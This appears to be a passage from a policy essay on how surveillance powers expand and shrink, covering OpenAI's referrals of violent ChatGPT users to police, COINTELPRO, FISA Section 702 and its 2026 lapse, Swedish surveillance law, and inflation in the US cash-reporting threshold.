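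Some of the people OpenAI reports are plainly dangerous. In one case, it told the FBI about a man who had described in detail how he would kidnap, rape and murder his former girlfriend in Florida. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from contacting her or owning a gun (bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*).

Other cases are much harder to judge. Mint describes a Texas teenager who spent hours with ChatGPT role-playing an attack on his school, and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. His messages sound at least as alarming as what is publicly known of Van Rootselaar's. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. The company's lawyers had argued for more privacy, and OpenAI said that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person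 and their family.

Lawsuits now push the other way. Victims and their families filed seven suits in April 2026 and another 30 in September, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*. The province of British Columbia has also sued, asking a court to change how OpenAI handles violent conversations. The column observes that a company that looks for danger may face more liability than one that never looks. If courts agree, a company that scans conversations will have a strong reason to report doubtful cases, because it could be sued for failing to report a killer.

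In Canada, ministers have threatened to make reporting compulsory. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compares this to asking Google to monitor everyone's emails. The comparison seems fair, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages as well as their plans.

The scanning also serves purposes other than preventing violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, far more than the referrals over violence. American law requires companies to report such material once they know about it. OpenAI also plans to use warning signs found by scanning someone's recent chats to help decide what ChatGPT will tell them.

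Governments can ask for stored conversations too. OpenAI reported 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. Requests for other account information rose from 224 to 620. These are small numbers for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and some of the increase may reflect its growth.

Outsiders have had more trouble getting information about OpenAI's own decisions. British Columbia's attorney general said the company refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (paNOW, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). It has promised regular safety reports from early 2027, which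 may make its criteria easier to judge.

### Licence holders and retail buyers

A licence to work with plague and a signature for cold medicine both put a person's name on a list, but they create different kinds of lists. The plague researcher has asked to do something unusual and can choose other work. The list of licence holders is short, so investigators can use it immediately if bacteria go missing. A list of cold medicine buyers is nearly useless until the police search it for a suspect or a pattern, and then it works like comprehensive surveillance limited to one product.

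The two systems also deal with evasion differently. A regulator can check for forged licences using its own register, but to look for groups of pseudoephedrine buyers it has to learn more about all the buyers, such as which of them know each other.

A short list can still do great harm to the people on it. The AEC's files covered a small part of the population, but they described people's friendships and politics in detail. The pathogen checks are less intrusive because most of their criteria are specific facts.

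The European rules on explosives show that a government can control a common chemical without logging every buyer. They restrict the concentrated form, license exceptions and leave most other purchases unrecorded. AI companies can similarly reserve dangerous capabilities for verified users, which would give them less reason to read everyone else's conversations. But this would probably not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The employees who wanted to call the police were worried about what the user intended to do, which controls on materials or capabilities would not have revealed.

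## How have surveillance powers outgrown their first purpose?

Many surveillance powers have outgrown the purpose that justified them, often without anyone breaking the law. A legislature may openly extend a power, or word it so broadly that it covers far more than the danger under discussion. Officials may ignore its limits. An agency may collect information lawfully for one purpose and later search it for another. These problems need different remedies, since a judge can stop an unlawful search but not one the statute allows.

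The best-documented cases come from the United States and Britain, where courts, legislators and leaks have made some of the record public. Countries that allow no such scrutiny may well have done worse. Most of the cases concern powers to watch people, so they are a better guide to what might happen to a register of DNA buyers than to a uranium ledger.

### The FBI and the Church Committee

In 1956 the FBI started a secret programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt the American Communist Party. The FBI had a real security concern, since the party took money from Moscow and some of its members had spied for the Soviet Union. By 1968 the bureau had extended the programme to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black civil rights and nationalist groups, and the student left.

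Besides watching people, FBI agents sent anonymous letters to wreck their marriages and tried to get them sacked. The FBI tapped Martin Luther King's phones because it believed one of his advisers had communist ties, and it also bugged his hotel rooms. In 1964 it sent him a recording with an anonymous letter, which he took as a suggestion that he kill himself.

The programme came to light after activists stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971. Four years later, the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee found that FBI headquarters had built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters. The FBI had also investigated the NAACP, a leading civil rights organisation, for over 25 years to look for communist infiltration, even though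 a report in the first year said that the group tended to avoid communist activities.

The committee also described an arrangement that began in 1945, when three telegraph companies agreed to give the government copies of international telegrams so that code-breakers could read foreign governments' messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, later took it over. When the companies moved from paper to magnetic tape in the 1960s, the NSA could sort telegrams by name, and it began picking out those of Americans on its watch lists, including opponents of the Vietnam War. By the 1970s its analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

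The FBI's domestic investigations seem to have produced little. Congress's auditors studied a sample of the 17,528 investigations of individuals in 1974 and found that 1.3 per cent led to a conviction. The conviction rate alone is not a fair test, because agents may watch a spy for years without wanting to arrest anyone. But only about 2 per cent of the investigations gave the FBI advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal.

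Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally has to show a special court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, counts 606 targets in 2025 under the parts of FISA that require individual orders. Of these, 49 were "US persons", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies.

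Judges do not catch every error in wiretap applications. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Still, the inspector general could find them because the FBI had to put its reasons in writing.

### Secret searches for drugs

Police who search a house under a warrant normally tell the owner at the time. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, let judges approve a delay if immediate notice might lead to problems such as the destruction of evidence. Officers can then enter while nobody is home and reveal the search weeks later. Supporters presented the Act as a response to terrorism, but this provision covers any federal crime.

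The federal courts publish counts of the requests, which include requests to extend a delay.

| Year to 30 September | All requests | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 | 37 |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 | 51 |

In 2013, 84 per cent of requests for delayed-notice search warrants concerned drugs and about 0.5 per cent concerned terrorism. This looks like a terrorism power that the police took over for drug cases, but the Justice Department has a reasonable answer. Several courts had already allowed delayed notice before 2001, and the Patriot Act gave them a common standard. Terrorism investigators also have less need of these warrants because they can use FISA to search homes secretly.

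The drug searches were lawful, and a judge approved each one. The power expanded when Congress wrote the provision. Anyone who voted for it because of the attacks also voted for a general police power, which, unlike some other parts of the Act, had no expiry date.

### British councils and school catchment areas

A similar mismatch caused a scandal in Britain. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies, from the intelligence services to local councils. Councils could have people secretly followed and find out whom someone had called, but they could not listen to the calls. The permitted purposes included preventing or detecting crime, even minor crime.

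Starting in February 2008, officials from Poole council in Dorset followed Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. The family had done nothing wrong. In 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled the operation unlawful. Other councils had used the same law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, against dog fouling and littering.

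The campaign group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 authorised operations by 372 councils in the two years to March 2010, or about one a month for each council. Many concerned benefit fraud or rogue traders. Parliament passed the Act partly to put existing surveillance on a clear legal footing, so newspapers were misleading when they called it an anti-terrorism law, as they often did. Under the Act, some councils were recording and authorising work that they might previously have done without formal rules. But even the councils' own association thought some had gone too far, and in 2008 its chairman urged them not to use these powers for trivial offences such as dog fouling.

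Parliament narrowed the powers in 2012. Since November of that year, councils in England and Wales have needed a magistrate's approval to follow anyone secretly. The suspected offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or involve selling alcohol or tobacco to children. Dog fouling and littering no longer qualify because they carry only fines.

### From business records to everyone's phone calls

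From 1998, the FBI could ask the FISA court for records from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms, if the records concerned a suspected foreign agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act extended this power to "any tangible things" from any organisation, for investigations of international terrorism or spying. Librarians protested that the FBI could find out what people read, but few people outside the government foresaw how the power would be used.

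In 2006 the FISA court accepted that practically all American telephone records could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations, because analysts needed the whole set to find the connections inside it. Phone companies then gave the NSA daily records of the numbers involved in each call, its time and its duration, but not what anyone said. The NSA had been collecting such records since 2001 on the president's authority alone, so the ruling gave an existing program a legal basis. The public learned of it in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders.

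The rules for searching the records were much tighter than the rules for collecting them. An analyst needed reasonable suspicion that a phone number had links to terrorism, and in 2012 the NSA searched with fewer than 300 numbers. But it could follow each number to its contacts, then to their contacts, then to the contacts of those people. If everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach about a million people.

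Officials said this programme and Section 702 had together contributed to 54 terrorism cases. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified files, examined the evidence. In January 2014 it reported that it could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. The programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, a man who had sent money to a Somali militant group.

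A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. FISA judges had repeatedly decided that it did, so it is hard to call this simple lawbreaking by officials. The NSA had followed a secret interpretation that most voters and many legislators did not know about.

A month later Congress ended the programme with the USA Freedom Act. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could ask for those within two steps of a number that the court had approved. The law was narrower, but in 2018 the NSA still received more than 434 million call records, including duplicates, from orders covering 11 targets. That year it also deleted all the records it had received since 2015, because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to hold.

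The NSA stopped using the system in early 2019. The oversight board later found that it had cost $100 million over four years and produced only 15 intelligence reports. Section 215 expired in March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal. The narrower law from before 2001 came back into force, although investigations already under way could continue under the wider one. Agencies still obtain some business records through FISA. ODNI counted 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers in the records they received in 2025, up from 63,260 the year before.

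### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of FISA is the largest of these programmes and has the best evidence of usefulness. Like the phone programme, it began with secret orders from President George W. Bush after the 2001 attacks. *The New York Times* revealed in 2005 that the NSA was intercepting some international calls and emails without warrants. Congress authorised a version of this in 2007 and replaced that authority with Section 702 in 2008.

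The argument for Section 702 is that American companies carry and store much of the world's communications. Under the 1978 rules, the NSA might need an individual court order to read a foreigner's emails simply because they were stored on a server in California. Section 702 removed that requirement for foreigners outside the United States.

Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA court a "certification" that describes the kinds of intelligence they want and the procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what they collect. If the court approves, the government can choose targets for up to a year without asking a judge about each one. An analyst picks an email address or phone number and records why its user is probably a foreigner abroad with useful information. The government then orders an American company to hand over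 the communications.

ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 20 per cent more than in 2024 and nearly four times as many as in 2013. The number of people may be somewhat lower, because the agencies count an address as a separate target until they learn that it belongs to someone already on the list.

Targets also write to Americans. If a target in Karachi emails a cousin in Ohio, both sides of the exchange go into the database. Officials call this *incidental collection*, though it is a foreseeable result of the programme. The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans it affects.

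Agencies can then search the database for a particular American's name, phone number or email address. These searches, called queries, are at the centre of the political dispute. They collect no new data, but agencies can use them to learn about an American cousin from information gathered about a foreigner in Karachi.

The FBI is allowed to receive communications only from targets relevant to its full national security investigations. In 2025 these made up about 3 per cent of all targets, or roughly 10,600. But the FBI's work is mostly domestic, so it has more reason than the other agencies to search these communications for information about Americans.

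### The improper searches

For years the FBI searched the database on an enormous scale, under rules that required each search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In an April 2022 opinion, which the government published a year later, the FISA court described many searches that failed this test. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a pseudonymous blog post by Locke Step, repeats the widely reported total of more than 278,000. Published accounts differ on the length of the period this total covers, so it is not a reliable annual rate.

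Some of the searches had no plausible connection to foreign intelligence. Agents looked up 133 people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, as well as suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. An analyst ran the names of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough foreign ties to satisfy the rule.

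The FBI blamed misunderstandings of the standard. Its software also made mistakes easy, because a routine check of several databases included Section 702 data unless the user opted out. In 2021 and 2022 the bureau reversed that default, required lawyers to approve large batches of searches and retrained its staff. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, shows that the FBI's searches for US persons fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024.

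Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024 and wrote many of these fixes into law, among 56 changes by CyberScoop's count. FBI staff must now justify each search for a US person in writing and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The FBI can no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, except to deal with a threat to life or to meet its legal duty to disclose evidence, for example to a defendant. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212-212 tie.

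The same law widened the programme by expanding the kinds of company that the government can order to help and by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. In February 2025 the FISA court rejected the first application to collect information about drugs because the procedures did not protect US persons well enough. In April it approved a revised version, under which only the CIA and NSA may collect information for their own use.

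Congress added drugs lawfully and openly, and the expansion may be a good idea, given how many Americans die of overdoses. But a programme created mainly with terrorists and foreign governments in mind now also covers the financing of cocaine.

### What the 2025 figures count

ODNI reports that the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center used 7,724 search terms for US persons in 2025. The FBI reported another 7,413. The NSA also made 8,328 searches of data such as the time and address of a message, but not its contents. This last figure counts individual searches rather than search terms, so it shouldn't be added to the others.

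| Agency | What it counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, NSA and National Counterterrorism Center | Search terms for US persons | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| FBI | Search terms for US persons | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| NSA | Searches of data without contents | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

The number of search terms is different from the number of people searched for. One American may account for ten terms, including several email addresses and a passport number, and an agency that uses the same term 50 times counts it once. The FBI counts every term in a batch as a US-person term if any one of them is, which inflates its total. Its annual count runs from December to November.

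The FBI figure is still 94 per cent below that of 2022. ODNI says it increased "slightly" in 2025, which understates a 34 per cent rise, though the rise was from a low base. For more than half of the terms, the American was already a target or subject of an FBI investigation. Another 786 terms were used mainly to protect the person, who might, for instance, be the target of foreign hackers.

Other figures suggest that ordinary policing has not become the database's main use. For each year from 2023 to 2025, the FBI reported that it had opened no criminal investigations based on Section 702 data into Americans who posed no national security threat. This count excludes use of the data in investigations that were already open. The FBI ran 1,081 searches solely for evidence of a crime in 2025, up from 113, but it ran all of them to meet disclosure duties.

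In 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier had stopped. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the court had found the FBI's searches more than 99 per cent compliant. If that rate applied to all 7,413 terms, fewer than 75 would have involved improper searches.

### The filters

These numbers depend on what the agencies count as a search. Suppose an FBI agent opens a foreign target's messages. This doesn't count as a search for a US person, because the agent hasn't named an American. The software then lists everyone the target has written to, and the agent selects a cousin in Ohio. The agent can now read the exchange that a search for the cousin would have found, but the system may not have recorded a search for a US person.

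According to a WIRED report summarised in Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a FISA court opinion declassified in 2025 described an FBI tool of this kind, called a "participants filter". In March 2026 the court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the FBI, CIA and NSA were in this way avoiding audits and leaving searches out of the annual count.

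There is a case for treating a filter differently from a query, because an analyst who is entitled to read all of a target's messages could find the cousin's by scrolling, and the filter only saves time. This argument is fairly convincing for a target with 20 correspondents. It is much less convincing if an analyst can open the messages of thousands of targets at once and filter for one American, which is effectively a query.

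Outsiders cannot tell which of these was more common, because the March opinion is still secret. The government missed a 13 September legal deadline to declassify it, according to *The American Prospect*. Reported searches did fall, but an unknown part of the fall may reflect a change in how agents searched rather than how often. The 99 per cent figure has the same weakness, because nobody can audit a search that the system didn't record.

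### Is Section 702 useful?

The evidence for Section 702 is much stronger than it was for the phone programme. In 2014 the oversight board that had found little value in Section 215 identified about 30 cases in which Section 702 had provided the first lead to an unknown terrorist or plot. In the best-known case, the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan in 2009 when Najibullah Zazi, who was living in Colorado, wrote to ask about making explosives. The FBI followed Zazi and stopped a plan to bomb the New York subway.

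The government says more than 60 per cent of items in the president's daily intelligence briefing rely on information from the Section 702 programme, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The government's fact sheet says the programme provides roughly nine-tenths of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats. In June 2026 the heads of the armed forces warned that losing it would put troops at greater risk, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). These claims come from people who want to keep the power, and the briefing figure doesn't measure how many attacks the programme has prevented, though few critics say it is useless.

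Most of the disagreement is about searches for Americans' names. The NSA found Zazi by watching a foreigner, without needing such a search. In 2023 a narrow majority of the oversight board, with two members disagreeing, recommended requiring the FISA court's approval for most searches for US persons. The majority said the government had offered little evidence that these searches were valuable.

Opponents of a warrant requirement say the government has already collected the messages lawfully and should not need permission to look at them again. Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, told Congress that it would be a mistake to require a warrant in terrorism and espionage cases (KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026)). A warrant requirement could also make it harder to help victims. An agent who wants to warn a company about hackers may have no evidence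 that the company has done anything wrong, and so could not get an ordinary warrant. Congress could solve this with an exception for people who consent or are in danger, as some proposals do.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) has long argued that the FBI should need a warrant before it reads Americans' messages. Some judges have moved in that direction. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that a search of the database needs its own justification under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. A trial judge later ruled that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant, though she let prosecutors keep the evidence. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article written partly for readers in Asia, points out that a warrant rule would protect only US persons. Even a strict one would not help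 the foreigners whose messages are in the database.

### The law lapsed, but the collection continues

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Republican rebels in the House blocked both an 18-month renewal and a five-year one, so Congress extended the law only until 30 April (CBS News' *Controversial surveillance program extended by House but only until April 30*). The House then passed a three-year bill by 235 votes to 191. It added penalties and reviews but no warrant requirement. House leaders had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate would not accept. Hours before the deadline, both chambers agreed to extend the law for another 45 days (KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026)).

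A compromise seemed possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte might control the data. They had accepted the law's safeguards when they trusted the people in charge, but most of those safeguards are checks by officials who answer to the president.

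On 5 June the Senate declined to take up the House's bill, by a vote of 47 to 52. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House failed to pass a short extension on 11 June, and Locke Step gives the count as 198 to 218. Those are the latest reported votes on renewal. The law lapsed at the end of 12 June.

Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), existing court orders remain in force until they expire, and companies must still obey them. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. The FISA court approved a year of surveillance in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. In November Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number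 of foreign communications collected.

Supporters want to renew the law before a new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, meets in January. Clayton, the attorney general and the CIA director have asked for action by 9 December. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has proposed attaching Section 702 to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act now and expects that next year's Congress would pass "a very different 702".

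Opponents also object to renewing Section 702 through the defence bill. Neither chamber's version of the bill mentioned Section 702, so adding a renewal to the final text would deny members a separate vote on a warrant and leave them to accept the renewal or reject the whole bill. On 12 November, 27 groups asked congressional leaders not to add it. Senator Ron Wyden, who has fought earlier renewals, says in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he has never felt so close to real reform.

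The defence bill may not pass this year because of disputes over its cost and the war with Iran, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). The article also reports that leaders might combine the bill with a government funding measure due by 11 December.

Supporters warn that companies may stop cooperating in March and that the government might not get new orders in time. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, replies that once the government applies for new orders, the existing ones stay in force until the court rules. If the existing orders run out and Congress has not acted, the government will generally need a separate order for each target whose communications it collects inside the United States. It had 606 targets under such orders in 2025, compared with almost 350,000 under Section 702. In June two Republican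 committee chairmen urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

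## Why do security powers widen, and when do they shrink?

Security powers widen for several reasons, few of which require bad faith. They also shrink, usually after a court ruling, a change of government or an expiry date. Nobody knows how often either happens, because most of the evidence comes from cases that had already caused a scandal.

### Existing systems are cheap to reuse

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh explained how a modest decision can make a larger one more likely, though he did not claim that it always does. His simplest mechanism is cost, and street cameras are one of his examples.

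Suppose a city thinks catching speeding drivers is worth $9 million, and a camera network to do it costs $8 million. The city also thinks recognising the faces of wanted people is worth $3 million. That would take the same cameras plus $2 million of software, so a system built only for face recognition would cost $10 million, far more than it is worth to the city. But once the speed cameras are up, adding face recognition costs only $2 million, so it becomes worth buying even though the city values it no more than before.

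Something similar happened to Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. The European Union started it in 2003 to work out which country should handle each asylum claim. Since 2015 police have also been able to search it for suspects in terrorism and other serious crimes. Governments would have struggled to justify creating a police register mainly of asylum seekers, but it was easier to give police access to a database that already existed.

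The AI Now Institute essay criticizes most definitions of function creep, including Koops's, for attributing it to a system's technical properties and overlooking politics. This is a little unfair to Koops, since *The concept of function creep* also connects function creep to policy spillovers and ratchet effects. But politics clearly matters, because even when a system is easy to reuse, somebody has to want the new use and have the power to approve it.

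### Definitions and precedents

The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi studied the official justifications for Swedish surveillance laws between 1945 and 2013. His summary of the findings, *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), shows how a narrow exception can become a precedent.

An attack does not automatically widen security powers. A Swedish law of 1973 let the authorities tap the phones of suspected members of terrorist groups whom Sweden wanted to deport but could not, because of the danger they faced elsewhere. It usually applied to no more than three people a year. After an assassin killed Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the law to Swedish citizens, but decided that further exceptions were "out of the question".

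Sweden relaxed the limit after the attacks on the United States, Madrid and London. In 2007 a new law let the Swedish Security Service use preventive surveillance much more widely, and the government argued that this was not a major change because the 1973 law already allowed something similar. Legislators had accepted the original exception because it affected almost nobody, but the government now cited it to justify surveillance of other people. This fits a mechanism Volokh describes, in which people take a law's existence as evidence that its principle is acceptable.

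Sweden then loosened the rules on who could be watched. The 2007 law required "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit a serious crime. An evaluation found this standard hard to meet, because evidence of a future crime is scarce, and police who have it can usually open an ordinary investigation. Since 2015 a "significant risk" has been enough, with a lower standard for people who belong to a dangerous organisation.

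A 2012 law used a vaguer test. It let police obtain records of past communications, including a phone's location, if the information might be particularly important in preventing or detecting crimes that carried at least two years in prison. The test depended on how useful the records might be, so police didn't need to suspect the phone's owner of anything.

### New technology under old rules

A power can also become more intrusive without any change in its wording. Naarttijärvi attributes this to altered *affordances*, the things a technology allows people to do. In the 1960s, phone records showed which numbers someone dialled from a landline. Mobile phone records can show where a person went minute by minute, and software can analyse many people's records together.

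Swedish legislators nevertheless reviewed the law several times and repeated, almost word for word, an old assessment that such records were much less sensitive than the calls themselves. They changed their approach only after the EU's highest court rejected this view. Reviewing a power only when somebody proposes to amend it would therefore not have helped here.

### Safeguards that get in the way

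Governments can also weaken the protections around a power without changing its purpose. Naarttijärvi calls this a safeguard rollback. In 2008 Sweden allowed its military signals intelligence agency, the FRA, to collect communications from cables crossing the border. After a public outcry, the government promised to keep this collection clearly separate from law enforcement. The police and the Security Service could receive relevant reports but could not direct the collection.

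In 2013 they gained the right to direct collection towards subjects that interested them. To compensate, the law barred them from receiving intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. The government later decided this was impractical, because the FRA would have to stop reporting on a terrorist plot as soon as police opened an investigation into it. In 2019 Sweden replaced the restriction with a rule that police could not use the intelligence in criminal investigations and generally should not give it to the investigators.

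The government's argument about the terrorist plot is good, but inconvenience alone is a poor reason to remove a safeguard, because any effective safeguard will sometimes inconvenience someone. Naarttijärvi adds that these changes attract little public attention because they are technical, even when they greatly affect how a power works in practice.

### Emergency laws

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew through a *ratchet effect*. The government expanded sharply during the world wars and the Depression, then shrank after each crisis, but not to the size it would have reached without it. Officials and interest groups had come to depend on the new powers, courts had approved some of them, and the public had grown used to them.

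Security laws can outlive the crises that prompted them. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with Germany and its allies. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country during a financial panic. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in 1974. Parliament kept renewing or replacing the act, despite its name, until a permanent law took over in 2001.

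Higgs's theory also predicts that governments will give up much of the power they gain in a crisis. The American office that censored international mail during the Second World War closed in 1945. But the government's arrangement with the telegraph companies began that same year, so part of the wartime practice continued in secret.

### Fear of missing an attack

Jack Goldsmith led the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004. In *The Terror Presidency* (2007), he described officials who read daily lists of possible attacks and knew they would take the blame if they missed one. An official gets little credit for closing a harmless file but may face a public inquiry for closing the wrong one. Goldsmith also found that officials feared prosecution for breaking the law, which made some more cautious.

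Banks, which must report transactions they find suspicious to the US government, seem to face similar pressure, and their reports are easier to count. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in suspicious activity reporting warrants another look* found that these reports grew faster after the attacks of 2001, although the legal duty had not changed. Banks may have become more worried about their reputations, but stricter regulators or an increase in reportable transactions could also explain the trend. More recently, OpenAI increased its police referrals after it missed the killer in the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

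### The shrinking value of $10,000

American banks must report the name, address and taxpayer number of anyone who pays in or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day. The Treasury set this threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation (GAO, *Currency Transaction Reports*, 2024). In 1972, $10,000 was more than a typical household's annual income (Bipartisan Policy Center, *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?*).

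Prices are now about eight times as high. The consumer price index averaged 41.8 in 1972, according to the Minneapolis Fed, and stood at 337.511 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The threshold's present value in 1972 dollars is therefore:

$10,000 × 41.8 / 337.511 = about $1,238

The threshold has fallen by 88 per cent in real terms. It would have to be about $80,700 to cover only transactions as large as those it covered in 1972.

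The early filing figures come from the trade publication BankTech and the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986). The later figures come from GAO and from *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports.

| Period | Cash reports filed | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | About 3,500 | 3,500 |
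| January 1985 | 68,218 in the month | 820,000 |
| By February 1986 | Over 270,000 a month | 3.2 million |
| Fiscal year 2002 | 12.9 million | 12.9 million |
| Fiscal year 2023 | 20.9 million | 20.9 million |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 21.5 million | 21.5 million |

Many banks ignored the reporting rule until a court convicted the Bank of Boston in 1985. Reports then quadrupled in about a year, so inflation does not explain the early growth. In 1987 the Treasury required banks to add together related transactions made on the same day, and later rules covered more kinds of business. Software has also become better than bank tellers at spotting related transactions.

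Much of the system's present size is due to inflation, however. GAO calculated that if the threshold had kept up with prices, institutions would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer reports in every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023 they would have filed about 2 million instead of 20.9 million. Reporting therefore grew roughly tenfold without a vote, and no politician had to defend the increase. A fixed threshold can also weaken a rule over time. For example, better algorithms let AI developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so those models can fall below a compute threshold.

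In 2023, law enforcement agencies accessed less than 3 per cent of the reports filed over the previous ten years. Even so, an estimated 76 per cent of the agencies with direct access told GAO that a higher threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime.

The tax agency's criminal investigators have the best evidence for keeping the threshold low. In nearly half of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a cash report for less than $20,000, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. But FinCEN's figures imply that only about 1 per cent of the tax investigators' cases that year started with a cash report. The reports therefore seem most useful for looking up people who have already attracted attention, much like the register of cold medicine buyers.

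The agencies also don't pay for the reports. FinCEN's estimates imply that each one costs about $3.40 to file, while some bankers told GAO that it cost between $10 and $81. For 21.5 million reports, that is $73 million to $1.7 billion a year. An agency that gets the information free has little reason to give it up, even if it will probably never look at most of it.

Congress has heard about the problem for decades. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) said that the government could substantially reduce the number of reports without harming law enforcement, and that the volume made them harder to analyse. In September 2026 the Treasury was still working on a review due in January 2022. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the department might raise reporting thresholds and give banks credit for knowing their customers well (PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know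 Their Customers*).

A Senate bill would raise the threshold for cash reports to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). A House bill on the thresholds, *H. R. 1799* (2026), left committee in March.

Other financial reporting rules have recently narrowed, or at least stopped expanding. In November 2026 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve withdrew a 2020 proposal to lower the threshold for collecting information on transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026). Some businesses near the Mexican border must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, up from $200 under an earlier order (PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*).

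### Four powers that shrank

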